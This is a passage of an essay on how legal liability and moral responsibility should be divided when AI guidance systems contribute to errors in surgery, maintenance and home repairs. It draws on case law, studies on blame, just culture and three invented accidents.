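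Terms can't remove every claim. British law doesn't let a business use them to exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the new EU directive doesn't let a maker contract out of product liability. A claimant still has to show that the company owed a duty or that its product was defective, and older cases about published advice don't favor claimants. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. It treated the book's content as ideas and expression, to which product liability didn't apply. In 2021 the EU's highest court reached a similar result under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper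 a defective product.

American courts have treated aeronautical charts, unlike the mushroom encyclopedia, as products. The judges in the mushroom case compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool for finding one's way. An overlay that marks a valve in the user's camera view looks much more like a chart than a book, while a general explanation of how stopcocks work is closer to the encyclopedia. A reply to a photo, such as "close the one on the left", falls somewhere between them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than its ideas or expression. That case was about a teenager's suicide, and it didn't settle how the distinction applies to an instruction about a valve.

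The EU directive leaves a similar question open. It covers software, but its introduction says that information is not a product. A householder in Lyon whose assistant mixed up two valves in a photo could argue that the software malfunctioned. The company could reply that it had supplied incorrect information, as the newspaper had.

If a householder guided by an AI assistant closes the wrong valve, loosens a hose and floods the flat below, the neighbour's obvious claim is against the householder. The householder would then have to pursue the assistant's maker, with a screenshot of the conversation as the main evidence. For most floods, a lawsuit would cost more than the damage, so a home insurer is likely to pay, if the policy covers DIY accidents.

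## How responsibility should be divided

Responsibility for an error can mean owing an explanation, deserving blame, paying for the damage, or having to make sure it doesn't happen again. An insurer, for example, can pay for a flooded flat without deciding who was to blame. People who disagree about responsibility in AI-guided work often have different meanings in mind. The four main views place responsibility on the person who acts, the maker of the guidance system, whoever could most easily have caught the error, or the organisation that set up the work.

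### The person who acts

One view is that the person doing the guided work should be responsible for it, because nothing happens until they move their hands. Supporters add that a surgeon or a licensed mechanic has trained for the job, can see what they are working on and can refuse to go on. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) quotes a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

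The main argument for this view is that people stay careful when they have one clear duty. Marcotte, Krimmel-Morrison and Liao warn in the AMA Journal of Ethics that individuals can underperform when they share accountability. Less experienced nurses did catch fewer errors when they knew a colleague would check after them.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 participants across four studies to imagine a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly. Nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. This held even when they imagined being that human themselves, apparently because they saw the AI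 as less free to choose. The stories were about loans, so the numbers may not carry over to surgery or repair, but the results suggest that people tend to blame the human whether or not the human is at fault.

Elish calls the person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human nearest to a failure absorbs the blame for it, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout.

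The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to guided work. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The computer announced the stall, but the warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew ice could block these sensors and had started replacing them, but not yet on that aircraft. Much of the American news coverage was about the pilots.

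Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while the technician's display indicated that no dose had been delivered, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish attributes this to the technician having no way to see the malfunction and to investigators having already spent months on the cause before the public heard about it. By that reasoning, surgeons are more likely to be blamed, because they can nearly always see some tissue that, in hindsight, should have made them stop.

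*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions for holding somebody morally responsible: the person's actions contributed to the harm, and the person understood enough to have prevented it. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone while software blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each person six, four, two or one to choose from. People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the rest, but people with two felt about as responsible as people with six. A designer could therefore keep users feeling responsible by adding a useless option, and the researchers warn against such pseudo-choices. A headset that offers a mechanic only "done" and "abandon job" comes close to giving a pseudo-choice.

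Users may still be responsible for some errors. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't be. But the argument that blame makes users more careful applies only to errors that care could catch. Threatening a surgeon with blame can't help them see an error that is invisible in the operating room.

### The maker

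A maker can protect every user's patients by correcting the software, while a surgeon who learns to distrust an overlay protects only their own. The maker also chose how the system finds its target and can see patterns across thousands of users.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that people usually hold the operator responsible as long as a machine works as its manual specifies, because the manual tells the operator what to expect and so gives them control. If the machine behaves in some other way, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. A misplaced overlay seems similar to an exploding candle, unless the manual states that the overlay may be 5 mm out. The error then counts as normal operation and the operator becomes responsible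 for it, which is one reason to be suspicious of very general warnings.

Matthias thought this arrangement fails for learning machines. If a machine changes its own behaviour after delivery, neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Nobody has enough control to deserve the blame, which leaves what he called a responsibility gap. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. He thought society must either face this gap or do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

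Matthias's argument fits guidance systems less well than it fits the lift. Most AI in medical devices stops learning before it goes on sale. The maker can't predict which patients a device will fail on, but can measure how often it fails and decide whether it is reliable enough to sell. Matthias accepted that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly disclosing its dangers. In guided work, a person also always performs the act, so the problem may be that nobody both acted and knew enough.

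Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is too much responsibility, not too little. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and walked away. He owes the parents an explanation because he caused the death and because drivers have a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The same two conditions apply to the engineers, testers, safety consultants and users of an AI system, so they all owe the injured person an explanation, even if none of them was careless. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise trace the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology.

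Kiener's reply works when an explanation is missing. It is less satisfactory to someone who thinks blame is missing, although Kiener doubts that anyone needs blame once people answer properly for what they did.

A more practical objection is that a maker responsible for everything would also pay for harm caused by users who ignored its guidance. It might then raise prices, withdraw a tool that does more good than harm, or add too many warnings to each instruction. Companies currently tend to shift responsibility onto others. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation, while AI providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) raise the same worry about doctors in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*.

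### Whoever could most easily have caught it

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for carelessness. A party is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. The court has to make this comparison, usually without knowing any of the numbers well.

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) suggested that courts could take the easier approach of asking which side was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That side pays whether or not it was careless, so it has a strong reason to compare the costs properly itself. Calabresi calls such a party the cheapest cost avoider. In guided work, this means that responsibility should fall on whoever was actually better able to detect the error.

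This approach doesn't hold users responsible for what they couldn't see, or makers responsible for users who ignored a clear warning. It also avoids blaming users simply because they could easily have prevented the harm. A householder could prevent a flood by running a tap before loosening a hose, but one who doesn't know that this tests whether the water is off is unlikely to weigh the precaution properly against the risk.

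The idea has weaknesses. After an accident, the precaution that would have prevented it looks cheap because people overlook the hundreds of other precautions that would have seemed just as sensible beforehand. A party's ability to prevent an accident also depends partly on its own choices. A maker that deletes its records after a day can truthfully say that it had no way of noticing a pattern, so the test has to consider who could reasonably have had the ability, as well as who had it. Being the cheapest avoider is a reason for a party to pay and to fix things, but it doesn't by itself mean that the party deserves blame.

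### The organisation

An employer chooses the tools, the deadlines, the lighting and the number of staff. The problems that preceded the collapse of a 787 at Heathrow included missing manuals and a postponed repair, and the mechanic who fitted the pin controlled none of them. On this view, the hospital or airline should answer for the conditions it created.

The organisation must also decide how to treat the person who made the error. Many airlines and hospitals use an approach called just culture, which James Reason helped to popularise. Staff can report their errors without punishment, because an organisation that punishes honest errors soon stops hearing about them. But somebody who takes a risk they know is serious, without a good reason, can still face discipline. EU aviation law has drawn a similar line since 2014, protecting people whose actions match their training and experience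 but not people who are grossly negligent or who break rules on purpose.

Many versions add a category between the two, for shortcuts that have become so normal that people no longer notice the risk. The usual response is to coach the person and remove whatever made the shortcut attractive. Investigators can also apply a substitution test, in which they ask whether a colleague with the same training, in the same place and with the same information, might well have done the same thing. If so, punishment won't make the next person work any more safely.

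Critics of just culture ask who decides what counts as reckless. If managers do, they may find the mechanic reckless and the schedule acceptable. Or every error may be labelled a "system failure", so that no manager has to change anything. A hospital also can't inspect the inner workings of the software it buys, and a householder has no organisation to apply just culture.

### Three accidents

Three invented accidents bring out the differences between these answers.

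In the first case, a surgeon is removing bone near an artery at the base of the skull, guided by an overlay drawn from a CT scan. An hour into the operation, someone's elbow knocks the tracker on the head clamp, and the overlay shifts by 4 mm. The software still shows the excellent registration score it calculated at the start. The surgeon drills where the overlay shows solid bone and opens the artery.

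The second case happens in an aircraft hangar. An assistant correctly tells a technician to unplug connector P2 so that a pump can't start, and marks P2 in his headset. P3 is the same size, a few centimetres away and in shadow. He unplugs P3 by feel and says "done". The pump starts and injures a colleague's hand.

In the third, a bottling line has stopped, and the supervisor wants it running in ten minutes. A technician has switched off the power to line 3. As he starts to remove a guard, his assistant warns him that the tag on the machine belongs to line 4. He taps "continue", and the drive, which still has power, catches his sleeve and breaks his arm.

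| Accident | Who knew | Who could have checked | Who could have prevented it at least cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted overlay | Nobody in the room. The maker knew what a knocked tracker does | The surgeon, by touching a bony landmark with the tracked pointer and comparing its position on the screen | The maker, by adding a second tracker that would show when the first had moved |
| Neighbouring connector | Nobody, until the pump started. The aircraft's manufacturer knew the plugs were alike | The technician, by reading the label, or the colleague, by testing the pump | The aircraft's manufacturer, with plugs of different shapes. In service, the assistant's maker, by asking for the label before accepting "done" |
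| Overridden warning | The technician had the information. The supervisor knew about the rush | The technician, by reading the tag again | The technician, if such warnings are usually right. If not, the maker or the employer |

Suppose that an unnoticed knock causes the overlay to drift and leads to a serious injury in one operation in 20,000, and that the average harm is $1 million. The expected harm is then $50 per operation. Suppose also that a second tracker adds $20 per operation and catches 90% of knocks, while touching a landmark just before the dangerous stage takes a minute of operating time, worth $40, and catches nearly all of them. Each precaution on its own costs less than the harm it would prevent, so by Hand's formula the maker was careless to omit the tracker and the surgeon was careless to omit the check. But once the second tracker is in place, only $5 of expected harm remains,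 so the surgeon's $40 check costs more than the harm it would prevent.

The maker can prevent errors most easily, and what the surgeon should do depends on what the maker has done. A surgeon who doesn't know whether the system can detect a knocked tracker can't judge whether it is worth taking an extra minute to check.

### Where the answers agree and part

Most of the answers put the main responsibility for the drifted overlay on the maker. The exception is the view that the person who acts should be responsible, which has some force if the manual told the surgeon to touch a landmark at that stage and the hospital allowed time for it. Without such an instruction, blaming the surgeon makes them a moral crumple zone.

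The answers are more evenly split in the case of the neighbouring connector. The assistant chose the right target and described it correctly, so its maker has a good case that it isn't responsible, and the technician plainly unplugged the wrong thing. Just culture would treat this as an honest slip, particularly if colleagues have made it before. The cheapest avoider could be the aircraft's manufacturer, which the other answers would not normally hold responsible. But the assistant's maker may still be partly responsible. If its records show that 30 other technicians had unplugged P3 by mistake, it knew of a pattern that no single technician could see, and it could easily have acted on it.

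The technician's earlier warnings affect how much blame he deserves for overriding this one, even though all four answers seem at first to blame him. Suppose 39 of the 40 earlier warnings the assistant gave him that month were false. With alarms that are nearly always false and a supervisor waiting, most people would soon start tapping "continue". For that kind of shortcut, just culture prescribes coaching and a better alarm. If nearly all the earlier warnings had been right and the supervisor would have accepted a delay, tapping "continue" would look reckless.

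The remaining disagreement is mostly about money and blame, and it shrinks when the two are separated. Everyone whose work contributed to the accident can owe the injured person an explanation. The maker or the employer can usually pay, since they can insure themselves and spread the cost over many operations or repairs. Whoever can fix the weakness should fix it. Blame can be withheld until there is evidence that somebody knew of the risk and disregarded it. This won't satisfy people who think the person who performed the act should always pay, but it is hard to see what that rule would have achieved in the first case.

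### What a fair division needs

Without a record, nobody can tell which overrides of warnings were shortcuts and which were reckless. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when approving it. For guided work, the log should include the image, the instruction, the user's reply and the earlier warnings the user received, right and wrong. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA involving AI devices, of which at least 115 cited software or algorithm problems. Without such logs, it is difficult to tell whether software also played a part in the others.

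A record can also create a moral crumple zone, because it will show in detail that a technician tapped "continue" but won't include the supervisor's phone call. Employees may suspect that a headset that records everything is meant to catch their mistakes. There was a similar argument in aviation over cockpit voice recorders, and authorities restrict how those recordings can be used. Guidance records probably need similar limits, along with a right for the user and the injured person to see them. If only the maker can read the record, nobody else can check the maker's account of what happened.

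The user also needs time and a way to check the assistant's guidance. An employer that allows 20 minutes for a job that takes 18, then adds three minutes of checks, is in effect choosing to have staff skip the checks, even if its written policy requires them. A surgeon can check the overlay by touching a landmark with a pointer only if the system shows the pointer's position independently of the overlay, and a technician can check a label only if it is visible.

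Staff have a real choice about following an instruction only if they have the authority to refuse it. The technician on the bottling line needs to be able to stop for three minutes without justifying it afterwards, even when the warning turns out to be false. One way to find out whether staff have this authority is to count how often they use it. If nobody has refused an instruction or delayed a job in a year, either the system is extraordinarily good or staff don't believe they are allowed to.

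Makers also have to tell users about known faults in a way that helps them during use. "If anyone touches the head clamp, check a landmark before drilling" is a useful warning because it specifies when to act and what to do. Users can easily forget a notice they signed for months earlier, like the one at Heathrow.

Responsibility should depend partly on whether the user had the information, time and authority to stop. If the maker knew about a fault and kept quiet, it should answer for the errors that a warning would have prevented. A hospital that required a check but left no time for it should answer for the errors that the check would have prevented. A user who had all three and still went ahead has little ground to object to being held responsible. A householder has no employer to provide these conditions, so most of that duty falls to the maker.

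### When everyone is responsible

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) argues for joint accountability because health professionals carry the risk of a final decision that many other people have influenced. One objection is that sharing responsibility leaves no one accountable. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes responsibility spread over so many actors that it "effectively belongs to no one". Developers and hospitals don't agree on what to call the same system, which lets each group place responsibility elsewhere. That analysis builds on Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, who thought that accountability practices had not yet adjusted to harm from clinical AI.

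Kiener cites Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility isn't a pie, in which each person's slice shrinks as more people share it. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, neither is only half responsible for the death. So the surgeon's failure to touch a landmark doesn't reduce the maker's responsibility for the missing tracker, and the maker's omission doesn't reduce the surgeon's responsibility.

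Holding 30 people responsible doesn't help an injured patient who has to write to all of them. Kiener admits that holding everyone to account is impractical and that picking out a few is arbitrary. One solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do, and Kiener's later article argues that such a declaration makes it fair to single them out. A hospital could promise its patients that it will take responsibility first for any injury in a guided operation, and then recover what it can from the AI's maker.

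The person who agrees to take responsibility may be whoever has the least power to refuse. A contract that makes a junior technician "responsible for all guided actions" turns the technician into a moral crumple zone, someone who is blamed for the failures of a system they barely control. Whoever is held responsible first should therefore have some control over the system and enough money to pay compensation.

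Sharing responsibility can also make people less careful beforehand, as the nurses' results suggest, and a promise to pay afterwards doesn't solve that. Giving each duty to one named party should help. For the operation near the artery, the maker would be responsible for detecting a moved tracker, the hospital for the training and the extra minute, and the surgeon for the landmark check. Neither the surgeon nor the maker could then use the other's duty as an excuse for neglecting their own.
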